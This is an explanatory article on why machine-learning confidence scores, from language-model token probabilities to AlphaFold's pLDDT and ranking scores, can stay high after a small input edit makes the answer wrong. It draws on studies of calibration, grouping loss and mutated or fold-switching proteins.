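# Why a model's confidence can stay high when a small change to the input makes its answer wrong

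## What a confidence score is and when it should change

Many machine-learning models give each output a confidence score, a number for how likely that output is to be correct. Biologists use these scores to choose which predicted protein structures to build on, programmers to decide how closely to read generated code, and companies to choose which of a chatbot's answers a person should check. All of them rely on wrong outputs getting lower scores than right ones. But a model can repeat its earlier answer with the same confidence after a small change to the input has made that answer wrong.

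Suppose a program reads a debate question and an argument, then decides whether the argument is for or against. The question is whether uniforms should be worn at school, and the argument is that uniforms worsen the social divisions that schools want them to remove. The right answer is "against". Changing "worn" to "banned" in the question, with the argument unchanged, makes the right answer "for". This example comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). An input and the version produced by such an edit form a matched pair. A program that answers "against" both times with 90% confidence is wrong on one of the two, and its confidence can't be used to tell which.

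### Where the number comes from

A confidence head is a part of a network trained to predict how accurate the network's own output is. The best-known one belongs to AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. It gives every residue (each amino acid in the chain) a value called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. The head learns to predict this value by comparison with experimental structures, as Cazals and Sarti (2026) explain in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*. A pLDDT of 90 is a predicted score on an accuracy test, not a 90% chance of being right. *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score* reports that AlphaFold's scores for the contact between two proteins also have no simple interpretation as probabilities. In practice, people use cut-offs. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction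 for the human proteome*, take a pLDDT above 70 to mean that the backbone is generally correct, and one above 90 to mean that the side chains mostly point the right way too.

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one. The confidence score for a whole answer can be the average or the product of these probabilities. For example, four tokens at 0.9 each have an average of 0.9 and a product of 0.66. Both scores measure how likely the text is as a continuation, not whether it is correct. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, completed a function that clears a list of jobs. The line it wrote had an average token probability of 91% but contained a known bug. Among thousands of completed lines, only 52% of those with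 an average above 90% passed their tests.

Stated confidence is the probability or phrase a language model writes when asked how sure it is. It is popular because it requires no access to the model's internals. One hybrid method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the token "True". Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the network's internal activations.

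### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy on average. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. It is perfectly calibrated if 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are right. If only 70 in the first group are right and the second group is unchanged, the first group's confidence is 20 points too high, and the average gap over both groups is 10 points. This average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

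Calibration error has a well-known weakness. A model that gets 72% of its tasks right can report 72% confidence every time and have a calibration error of zero, without showing which answers to distrust. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Always reporting 72% gives this model a score of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. If half the answers are right, a model that always reports 50% scores 0.25 without using any information about individual answers.

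Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

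Different confidence scores from one model can rank the same answers very differently, so "the model's confidence" is ambiguous unless the score is specified. In the question-answering conversations of *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence initially had an AUROC of 0.564, hardly better than chance, while token likelihood, a probe and the probability of "True" were all near 0.85. After the user had tried to persuade the model, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and likelihood fell to 0.630. Some scores also barely vary, and a score that stays at its maximum cannot respond to an edit. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested small open models that stated the maximum confidence on roughly 87 to 97% of answers.

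AUROC can also make a score look better than it is when it pools questions of different difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two questions with ten responses each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. On the hard question, one response is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5 because every response has the same score. In the paper's measurements on five real models, confidence was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than right from wrong answers to the same question. This was true for all five models and all four token-based scores tested. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, confidence was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. A matched pair is a hard test for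 such a score because the "worn" and "banned" questions appear about equally difficult.

### Two kinds of edit

An answer-changing edit is a small change that makes the previously correct answer wrong. A meaning-preserving edit leaves the correct answer the same. For example, "Should pupils wear uniforms at school?" has the same meaning as the original question. A model is oversensitive if its output changes after a meaning-preserving edit, and excessively invariant if its output stays the same after an answer-changing edit. The term "excessive invariance" comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which found both faults in the same image classifiers.

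Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this formally. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x and O(x) for the true label, and start from an input the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x). An edited input x* is a case of excessive invariance if three things hold:

- f(x*) = f(x): the output has not changed.
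- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and x* still has a true label.
- The distance between x* and x is no more than some small bound ε.

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the classifier still labels it a 3. The distance between the original and the edited image must be bounded, because otherwise any 8 that a classifier mistakes for a 3 would count as an edit of some other 3 in the data, and this kind of error would be no different from ordinary error. The edited image must also have a true label, because a smudge that nobody can read has no right answer.

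There is no agreed measure of distance between texts, so Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits that typically change the right answer. They did this for ten language datasets, and model performance fell by up to 25% compared with the original test sets. They also proposed a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which counts a set of neighbouring inputs as correct only if the model gets all of them right. A bad result shows that the model has missed a distinction. Even a model with a good result may miss others, since nobody can write out all the edits that would matter.

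Current models still have the fault seen in the models of 2020. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the contestant has a better chance of winning by switching. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave current models a variant in which the right answer is not to switch, and several answered "switch".

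### Four outcomes for one pair

A confidence score estimates how likely a model's answer to a particular input is to be right. It should change when that likelihood changes, which doesn't happen every time the input changes. Suppose a model answers the original input correctly with a confidence of 0.9, and the input is then edited so that the right answer is different. The model may or may not change its answer, and its confidence may or may not change. The last column below gives the Brier score over both inputs.

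| Answer to the edited input | Confidence | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and right | Stays at 0.9 | Right, with good reason for the confidence | 0.01 |
| New and right | Falls to 0.1 | Right, but someone checks it for nothing | 0.41 |
| Old and now wrong | Falls to 0.1 | Wrong, with a warning | 0.01 |
| Old and now wrong | Stays at 0.9 | Wrong, without a warning | 0.41 |

The worst outcome, and the one to look for, is a model keeping both its answer and its confidence after an edit makes that answer wrong. Confidence can also stay the same in the best outcome, when the model takes the edit into account and answers correctly. A test that only checked whether confidence drops after an edit would fail that model, though some drop is reasonable if the edited question is also harder. The Brier score alone can't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones either, since it gives 0.41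 both to an unflagged error and to a correct answer flagged for a needless check.

A model can report its confidence before answering, as the chance that it will solve the question, or afterwards, as the chance that the answer it wrote is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train language models to report both. On a matched pair, both numbers should fall after the edit if the model reliably repeats its old answer, because it then has no chance of solving the edited question and the answer it writes is wrong.

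### The arithmetic of an unchanged answer

Let a model give both inputs the same output with the same confidence c, and let exactly one of the two be right. The squared error is (1 − c)² where the output is right and c² where it is wrong. The mean over the pair is

[(1 − c)² + c²] / 2 = 1/4 + (c − 1/2)².

The squared term on the right cannot be negative, so the error is at least 0.25. It equals 0.25 only at c = 0.5, the confidence that fits a coin toss. The error rises to 0.41 at c = 0.9 and 0.49 at c = 0.99. For comparison, a model that is right nine times out of ten at a confidence of 0.9 has an error of 0.09.

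The right and wrong outputs have the same score, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so discrimination within the pair is at chance. This holds for any score, including one like pLDDT that is not a probability. But AUROC depends only on which score is higher, so the size of any drop in confidence has to be checked too. If confidence slips from 0.90 to 0.89 on the edited input, the AUROC within the pair rises from 0.5 to 1, while the squared error falls only from 0.41 to 0.40 and any sensible threshold still accepts the wrong answer.

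### How a good score fails every pair

An ordinary test may not reveal this problem. Suppose a model answers 1,000 inputs, all at a confidence of 0.9, and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those inputs. Now suppose each of those 900 inputs is edited so that the right answer changes, and the model ignores every edit. It gives 900 wrong answers at 0.9 and fails every pair, but its calibration on the original inputs is unchanged. The errors are hard to see even in mixed data. If one input in a hundred is edited this way, overall accuracy is 89.1%, less than one percentage point below the stated 90%.

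Published calibration results are averages of this sort. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pLDDT with measured accuracy on 10,215 protein chains held out from training, and the line of best fit was very close to the diagonal. This is good evidence about how the score behaves on average for proteins like those in the sample, but it doesn't show what happens to the score when one protein differs from another by a single harmful mutation.

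A confidence score can do well on both calibration error and AUROC without distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and a confidence score that depended on the question's difficulty but not on the answer. The score's calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, both better than many real methods achieve.

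Something similar happens with real data. A grounding verifier scores whether a statement about a patient's X-ray is supported by the radiologist's report and a cited reference text. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs by keeping the statement and citation the same and changing the report. For example, "Cardiomegaly is absent" is right for a patient with a normal heart size and wrong for one with an enlarged heart. A simple word-frequency baseline that never received the report had an AUROC of 0.966 on the main test set, higher than any of the untrained language models or public verifiers. On the pairs, it ranked the right case above the wrong one only half the time, because its input was identical in both. Verifiers trained on contradicted statements scored 0.984 to 0.992 on AUROC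 and about 0.9 on the pairs. The standard measure therefore showed a gap of only about 0.02 between verifiers that used the report and a baseline that never received it.

### Grouping loss and multicalibration

When accuracy varies among inputs with equal confidence, the problem is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a test that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. The test is calibrated because exactly 60% of them have cancer, but it may be that everyone in one half of the group has it and only 20% of the other half do.

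S is the reported score, Q is the true probability that the answer is correct for a particular input, and C is the average of Q over all inputs with the same score. The expected squared error is the sum of three parts. Calibration loss is the squared gap between S and C, grouping loss is the average squared gap between Q and C, and irreducible loss is the error due to chance that remains even when Q is known. On a test set of matched pairs where the model gives both inputs the same answer with a score of 0.9, S is 0.9, C is 0.5, and Q is 1 for one input and 0 for the other. The calibration loss is 0.4², or 0.16, the grouping loss is 0.5², or 0.25, and the irreducible loss is 0. The total is 0.41, which matches the earlier formula.

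Ordinary recalibration can remove only part of this loss. A rule that turns every 0.9 into a 0.5 removes the 0.16 but leaves the 0.25 of grouping loss, because any rule that uses only the score must treat both inputs alike. Grouping loss is normally hard to measure, since nobody knows the true probability for a single input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues could estimate only a lower bound, by dividing inputs with equal scores into regions and comparing the model's accuracy across regions. With a matched pair, the right answers are known, so the loss can be calculated directly.

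A language model's confidence can match its accuracy overall but not for particular groups of inputs, even when no input has been edited. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking the small model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Its overall confidence was close to its accuracy. When the results were split by nationality, the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people.

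Multicalibration addresses this problem most directly. It requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness. How useful this guarantee is depends on which groups are chosen. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined a predictor that was already calibrated by topic. On computer-security questions with a confidence of 70 to 80%, the predictor looked well calibrated, since 74.7% of answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest.

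This requirement is hard to apply to matched pairs for two reasons. First, a group has to be recognisable from the input itself, and nothing in an edited question shows that it was edited. "Questions that contain the word *banned*" can be a group, but "questions whose answer has just flipped" can't be unless the original is also available. Second, the usual approximate definition, which Fedorova and colleagues also use, allows large errors in rare groups. It permits each group a squared calibration error of up to α divided by the group's share of all inputs, where α is a small tolerance. If a model is wrong on every question in a group at a confidence of 0.9, the squared error is 0.81. With α at 0.01, that is within the limit if the group makes up less than about 1.2% of the inputs.

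## AlphaFold and mutated proteins

Laboratories have measured the structures of thousands of proteins both in their natural form, called the wild type, and with one amino acid replaced by another, so AlphaFold's predictions for both members of each pair can be checked. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) cites an estimate that 50 to 80% of all possible mutations leave the folded structure largely unchanged. If AlphaFold predicts the wild-type shape for one of these mutants with its usual confidence, both the shape and the confidence are right. The less common pairs, in which the mutation changes the shape, are the ones that test the confidence score.

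### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino-acid sequence. It first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. Two residues that tend to change together across the alignment are probably close together in the folded protein. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, describe how AlphaFold2 uses this information. One module turns the alignment into a grid with numbers for every pair of residues, and a second module turns the grid and the sequence into a structure. The program can then pass the structure back through the network to refine it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, produces the coordinates differently and can include DNA and small molecules, but it still uses an alignment. A single mutation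 that changes one letter of the sequence leaves the alignment virtually identical, according to *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes*.

pLDDT is AlphaFold2's prediction of its score on lDDT (local distance difference test). For each residue, lDDT measures how well the distances between atoms in the predicted structure match those in an experimental one. *Fold or flop* explains that AlphaFold2's confidence head learned to predict this score by training on proteins with experimentally solved structures. pLDDT covers only local accuracy, so it can stay high when AlphaFold gets two halves of a protein right but puts them together wrongly.

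Two other scores, pTM and ipTM, range from 0 to 1. pTM rates the overall fold, and ipTM rates how the chains of a complex fit together. AlphaFold 3 combines them in its ranking score. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) gives the formula for a complex as 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM, and AlphaFold also applies a penalty for clashing atoms. A complex with an ipTM of 0.5 and a pTM of 0.9 therefore scores 0.58 before any penalty. For a single chain, Feldman and colleagues use pTM alone.

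Almost all of AlphaFold's training structures are of stable, wild-type proteins. A sequence that never folds has no folded structure to put in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that supplied them. McBride, Polev and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation effects*, therefore stress that AlphaFold predicts what shape a protein takes if it folds, not whether it folds. The archive contains some mutants, but Liu and colleagues point out that paired structures of a wild type and its mutant are comparatively scarce, and that AlphaFold is trained to predict one structure per sequence, not the difference between two structures. The confidence head was probably trained on few examples in which the wild-type shape was the wrong answer.

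### One residue that changes the fold

Rop, short for Repressor of primer, consists of two identical chains. Each chain is a hairpin of two helices joined by a turn, and the two hairpins pack into a bundle of four helices. In the mutant A31P, proline replaces alanine at position 31, in the turn. Two independent crystal structures show that this one replacement rearranges the whole protein. Each helix in the native bundle runs in the opposite direction to its neighbours, but in the mutant some neighbouring helices run in the same direction, the bundle has the opposite handedness, and different residues pack together in its core.

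Vouzina, Tafanidis and Glykos (2024), in *The Curious Case of A31P, a Topology-Switching Mutant*, ran AlphaFold2 on native Rop, on A31P, and on four other variants that keep the native shape in experiments. Three of those four have a proline at position 30, next to the position mutated in A31P. AlphaFold2 predicted the native shape for all six sequences.

| Sequence | Change | Measured shape | Mean pLDDT | ipTM |
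|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Rop | None | Native | 97.8 | 0.898 |
| D30P | One replacement | Native | 97.0 | 0.887 |
| APA | Three replacements | Native | 96.9 | 0.882 |
| PG | Two replacements | Native | 95.2 | 0.867 |
| A31P | One replacement | Different | 93.7 | 0.867 |
| 2AA | Two added residues | Native | 77.1 | 0.641 |

The prediction for A31P lies 0.67 ångström (Å, a ten-millionth of a millimetre) from the measured structure of native Rop, closer than some of the correct predictions. Its mean pLDDT is 4.1 points lower than native Rop's but still well above 90. Its ipTM is the same as that of PG, which does have the native shape. The prediction for 2AA, also correct, has by far the lowest confidence. A biologist who used a mean pLDDT of 90 as the cut-off would therefore accept A31P, the only wrong prediction, and reject 2AA.

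pLDDT looks better when judged only by how it ranks the predictions. The wrong prediction has a lower pLDDT than four of the five correct ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.8, but six sequences are too few to measure properly how well pLDDT separates wrong predictions from correct ones.

The Protein Data Bank already held two structures of A31P with the correct shape, but Vouzina and colleagues decline to call the result a failure of AlphaFold. They argue that the method depends on evolutionary history, which engineered mutants lack, so it is natural that dozens of native-like Rop entries outweighed two exceptions. This explains the wrong shape well, but it is also a reason for low confidence in predictions for any engineered mutant, and AlphaFold's confidence was high. AlphaFold 3 also predicts the native shape for A31P, and its prediction is 0.80 Å from the measured structure of native Rop.

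A31P is also hard for other methods. Vouzina and colleagues used standard software to calculate energies for the competing structures, where a lower value means a more favourable structure. The wrong, native-like model of A31P scored −6013 and the real structure −5632, so the software ranked the wrong one as more favourable. The native-like model's problem appeared only in a long simulation of how its atoms move, in which its turns almost completely unfolded.

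GA98 is an engineered protein of 56 residues that folds into three helices. *MoDAFold* describes how replacing leucine with tyrosine at position 45 turns it into GB98, which folds into a four-stranded sheet with one helix. According to *SF-Cluster* (2026), a standard prediction from the full alignment gives the sheet form for both proteins, because relatives with that form dominate the alignment. The prediction is therefore right for GB98 but wrong for GA98.

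In *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?*, Makhatadze describes a variant of the protein U1A with four replacements, all involving amino acids that can carry an electric charge. In the laboratory, the variant had at least twice as much helix as the wild type and clustered in groups of three, whereas the wild type stays single. Yet AlphaFold2 and a similar program, RoseTTAFold2, predicted a structure for the variant within 1 Å of the wild type. So did OmegaFold and ESMFold, which use language models trained on protein sequences. Makhatadze's university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026), reports that every tool in the study gave confidence scores higher than its results warranted.

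### Thousands of measured mutants

Researchers write about proteins like these because they are surprising, so the examples can't show how common the problem is. Liu and colleagues took a broader sample of 6,967 pairs of wild-type and mutant proteins. The proteins in each pair differ by one amino acid, and both have crystal structures.

Crystal structures of the same protein vary a little from one experiment to the next, and a small difference between wild type and mutant may be no more than this variation. Liu and colleagues therefore used only wild types with at least five separate structures. They measured deformation at each residue as the typical change in its distances to neighbouring residues, and then took a ratio:

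normalised deformation = (average deformation between mutant and wild-type structures) / (average deformation among wild-type structures).

A ratio of 1 means the mutant differs from the wild type no more than two wild-type crystals differ from each other. Many mutations had a ratio close to 1 at the mutated residue, and the average was about 2.

Liu and colleagues then calculated the same ratio using AlphaFold 3's predictions instead of the measured mutant structures. Across all pairs, the predicted and measured ratios at the mutated residue had a correlation of about 0.55 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation fell to about 0.2 for the mutations with the largest effects, those whose deformation exceeded the wild-type average by more than five standard deviations. In a potassium channel with asparagine in place of aspartate at position 51, for example, the measured structure near the mutation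 moves far more than the usual variation, while the predicted structure stays within it.

Some of this fall could be a statistical effect, since a correlation often shrinks when a sample contains only extreme cases. But when Liu and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to a simple physical measurement, the change in how much of the protein's surface near the mutation is exposed to water, its correlation with deformation stayed near 0.6 at every cut-off. This measurement can't replace AlphaFold, because it requires the mutant's structure, but it shows that the extreme cases still contain a pattern.

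The correlation was about the same at every level of pLDDT, so the confidence score did not identify the better predictions. When Liu and colleagues kept only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90, the correlation fell even faster as the deformations grew. pLDDT may still have been a good estimate of lDDT, because if a mutation moves a few atoms slightly, nearly all the distances still match and a high score is correct. But the score doesn't help a biologist who wants to know what the mutation did.

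Boltz-2, a program that builds on AlphaFold 3's design, had similar results. AlphaFold 3 did worse on 181 mutants whose exact sequences were not in its training data. According to the methods section, the results for these mutants are consistent with the rest, but in the detailed comparison the correlation is consistently lower and becomes negative for the largest deformations. The figure of 0.55 is therefore probably too high for mutants that nobody has studied before.

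McBride and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about AlphaFold2. They compared 3,901 measured structures with predictions, using pairs of proteins that differ by one to three mutations and a similar measure of local deformation. For the deformation caused by the mutations, predictions agreed with experiments as well as different sets of experiments agreed with each other. Among more than 8,000 variants of a blue fluorescent protein, those with more predicted deformation at the residue that binds the light-emitting group also tended to be dimmer, with a correlation of −0.93 between deformation and brightness.

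AlphaFold's predicted structures therefore contain information about mutations, at least on average. The two studies are compatible, because an average over mostly small changes can hide poor predictions of the few large ones. In one example from McBride and colleagues, AlphaFold underestimated the effect of a mutation. The measured structures of the wild type and mutant differ by 1.6 Å, but the predicted structures differ by 0.3 Å. AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, was less useful than the structures. Selecting the predictions with the highest pLDDT weakened their link with function, and McBride and colleagues advise researchers to measure deformation instead of relying on pLDDT.

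AlphaFold also does well on natural variants whose shape hardly changes. In *AlphaFold 3 accurately models natural variants of Helicobacter pylori catalase KatA*, Gomez and Baylink (2025) solved the structure of KatA from a strain whose version differs from the well-studied one at four positions of interest. AlphaFold 3 placed all four residues correctly. Most of the changes are between similar amino acids, and Gomez and Baylink call the task relatively straightforward.

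The same study found another kind of confident error. The enzyme works as a group of four chains, but a public database holds an AlphaFold model of only one chain. In that model, the side chain at position 421 points the wrong way, despite a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90. In the real enzyme, a neighbouring chain helps hold that side chain in place, so modelling one chain alone left out information that the prediction needed.

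Small predicted changes can still be informative. *Predicting pyrazinamide resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis using a graph convolutional network* examined 664 variants of a protein in which mutations can make tuberculosis resistant to a drug. The structures AlphaFold2 predicted changed by only 0.107 Å on average, but they changed more for resistant variants (0.122 Å) than for susceptible ones (0.090 Å). *Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions* reports that mutations at a few positions change AlphaFold's predictions substantially, and that experiments confirm several of these effects. Mutations elsewhere change the predictions less, regardless of what experiments show. This difference between positions may explain some of the mixed results.

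### Mutations that make a protein less stable

Many harmful mutations make a protein more likely to unfold without giving it a new shape. The usual measure of this effect is ΔΔG, the change in the energy that holds the folded protein together. In *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability*, Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023) tested whether AlphaFold2's confidence score, pLDDT, reflects ΔΔG. They took 1,154 single mutations in 73 proteins with laboratory measurements of ΔΔG, and compared pLDDT before and after each mutation.

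The correlation between the change in pLDDT at the mutated residue and the change in stability was −0.17. This is the expected direction, with lower confidence for less stable proteins, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation. For pLDDT averaged over the whole protein, the correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Averaging can hide a local change. If pLDDT falls by 20 points at one residue in a 200-residue protein, the average falls by only 0.1.

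Pak and colleagues also report that 87% of destabilising mutations lowered pLDDT at the mutated residue. But among those mutations, the size of the drop did not correlate with the loss of stability, so a biologist could not use it to tell a mild mutation from a severe one.

AlphaFold's developers warn on their website that it is "not expected to produce an unfolded protein structure" when a point mutation destabilises a protein. This is a partly valid objection to this kind of test. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* separates mutations that distort the structure from those that mainly change how easily the protein unfolds. Experimentally solved structures of numerous T4 lysozyme mutants show that even a drastic mutation need not distort the fold. If a less stable mutant folds into the same shape, AlphaFold's structure is right and its confidence should stay high. The results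 of Pak and colleagues show that pLDDT is a poor measure of stability, but they don't show that AlphaFold was confidently wrong about 1,154 structures.

Pak and colleagues reply that a protein adopts its structure only because that structure is stable. AlphaFold also tends to give low pLDDT to naturally disordered regions, so they think it reasonable to expect pLDDT to drop when a mutation disrupts a fold. Someone who sees a pLDDT of 95 is likely to assume that the protein folds. McBride and colleagues tested that assumption on 147 similar sequences, of which 40 folded in the laboratory. Mean pLDDT did not distinguish the sequences that folded from those that didn't.

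The objection doesn't apply to A31P, GA98 or the mutants that Liu and colleagues studied. All of them fold, and experimenters have measured the structures that AlphaFold should have predicted.

Confidence at a particular site may also be more informative than a score for the whole structure. *Benchmarking TCR–pMHC structure prediction* examined mutations in a loop that immune proteins called T-cell receptors use to recognise their targets. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT in that loop tracked changes in binding strength more reliably than its ranking score or ipTM, which stayed the same or changed in ways unrelated to binding. However, the sample was small, and loop pLDDT rose for only five of the eight mutations that strengthened binding.

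### Replacing up to 70% of a protein

Feldman and colleagues damaged their proteins far more. They took 200 whose structures were released after AlphaFold 3's training cut-off, half of them single chains and half complexes, and replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 or 70% of the residues. They chose the most disruptive replacements they could, such as a large polar amino acid for a small water-repelling one, and favoured positions near the middle of the sequence, which are more likely to be in the protein's core.

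They compared each prediction with AlphaFold's own prediction for the unmutated protein. Their main measure was the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means two structures have the same overall fold. With 40% of residues replaced, single-chain proteins still had the same predicted fold on average, as did more than 40% of complexes. The contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half no longer matched the original prediction with 20% of residues replaced.

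AlphaFold 3's mean ranking score was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%. Researchers commonly treat 0.6 as the threshold for high confidence, so the average prediction still counted as high-confidence after harmful substitutions to a fifth of the protein. The mean fell below the threshold at 40%. Confidence tended to fall as more residues were replaced, with a correlation of −0.56 between the ranking score and the share replaced. Because 0.62 is so close to the threshold, many individual proteins probably scored below it at 20%.

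The confidence score fell further when Feldman and colleagues deleted residues instead of replacing them. Its mean was 0.76 with 1% of residues deleted, 0.68 with 3%, 0.60 with 5% and 0.48 with 10%. Most single-chain proteins kept their predicted fold even at 10%, so here the confidence score was a better warning than the predicted structure.

For the replacements, the researchers changed only the target sequence and left its original alignment in place, which might have kept the prediction from changing. They therefore repeated the test with new alignments built from the mutated sequences, and the predictions stayed slightly closer to the originals than before.

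Even the lowest mutation level means 15 replacements in a protein of 300 residues, so these edits are not minimal. Also, no one made the mutated proteins in a laboratory and measured what happened to them. Feldman and colleagues accept that a few lightly mutated proteins might keep their fold, but they consider this very unlikely to explain the results at mutation levels of 20% and above. They are probably right, given how they chose the replacements.

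However, many of the heavily mutated proteins would probably not fold at all, so the developers' objection applies again. They are also poor examples of excessive invariance in the strict sense, which requires the edited input to still have a right answer. The study is good evidence that AlphaFold 3 responds too little to severe damage, but the measured structures of A31P and of Liu and colleagues' mutants are better evidence of confident errors after a small edit.

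Some programs are more sensitive to mutations than others. Feldman and colleagues gave the 100 single-chain proteins to ESMFold, which works from one sequence without an alignment. Its predictions moved sharply away from the originals between 20 and 40% amino acid replacement, whereas AlphaFold 3's did so only at 70%. For one protein with 40% replaced, the TM-score between the original and mutated predictions was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. However, ESMFold is less accurate on standard tests, it missed the change in U1A, and nobody knows whether its new structures for the mutated proteins are correct. A disagreement between the two programs can still be a reason to check their predictions more closely.

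### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins naturally change between two structures, for example when they bind to a partner or the temperature changes. They are a useful addition to the heavily mutated proteins because both structures have been measured.

Feldman and colleagues tested 15 fold-switching proteins, replacing residues in regions that earlier experiments had linked to switching. When fewer than 40% of the residues were replaced, AlphaFold 3's predictions still changed little, with an average TM-score of 0.63 against the original prediction, and its ranking score stayed high. ESMFold's predictions diverged substantially once more than 10% of the residues had changed. The researchers did not measure which fold each mutated protein takes, so even here the right answer is inferred from earlier work.

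Chakravarty and colleagues ran a much larger study of fold-switching proteins, without mutating them. They generated more than 280,000 predictions for 92 proteins, using several versions of AlphaFold and two methods designed to make its output more varied. Both folds of most of these proteins were probably in the training data, yet all the methods combined found both folds for only 32 (35%). AlphaFold 3 by itself found both for seven. About 280,000 more predictions succeeded for only one of seven other proteins that were outside the training data.

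For a protein that has two folds, a prediction of either is correct. Predictions that match neither are clearer errors, and these became more common as confidence rose. The most successful method runs AlphaFold2 on small clusters of related sequences. Of all its predictions, 30% matched neither measured fold, compared with nearly 70% of its top-ranked predictions. The method found the less common fold for 18 proteins, but its high-confidence predictions included that fold for only seven of them.

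Some of the unmatched structures might be real intermediate shapes that nobody has observed yet. Chakravarty and colleagues checked two proteins whose intermediates experimenters have studied, and found that the unmatched structures did not match the intermediates of either protein.

One of the two was RfaH, a bacterial protein whose end section can form either helices or a sheet. The researchers also collected ten distant relatives of RfaH. In experiments, five of these switch folds and five always have the sheet. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted the sheet for all five that never switch, but they also predicted only the sheet for four of the five that do. The relatives differ at most positions, so they are not matched pairs, but the models again failed to distinguish related sequences that behave differently.

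RfaH also provides a test in which the edit removes part of the protein. The end section is helical while attached to the rest of the protein in its resting state, but it forms a sheet when alone. Given only the end section, AlphaFold2 predicted helices in all 25 attempts. Chakravarty and colleagues wanted to find out whether the network had memorised the helical form, so they ran this test without an alignment or refinement steps, which is not how a biologist would normally use the program.

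AlphaFold's predictions can respond to mutations in RfaH, however. *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues controlling the fold‐switch* used AlphaFold2 to test variants with one residue replaced, and the predictions supported the importance of residues that the researchers' simulations had already identified.

### Confidence and familiar structures

AlphaFold usually produces several candidate structures for a protein and uses its confidence score to pick one. Feldman and colleagues tested these picks on 100 unmutated proteins without close relatives in the training data, using five candidates for each. AlphaFold 3 picked the most accurate candidate about 25% of the time and AlphaFold2 at most 35%, compared with 20% for picking at random. The mistakes usually made little difference because the candidates were so similar. On average, AlphaFold 3's pick had a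 TM-score about 0.01 below that of the most accurate candidate, although the largest gap was 0.17.

AlphaFold 3's ranking score did much better at comparing different proteins, where its correlation with measured accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes. The language models that Zhou and colleagues tested had the same weakness within a single question. A wild type and its mutant are probably hard for the score to compare too, since they are almost the same protein.

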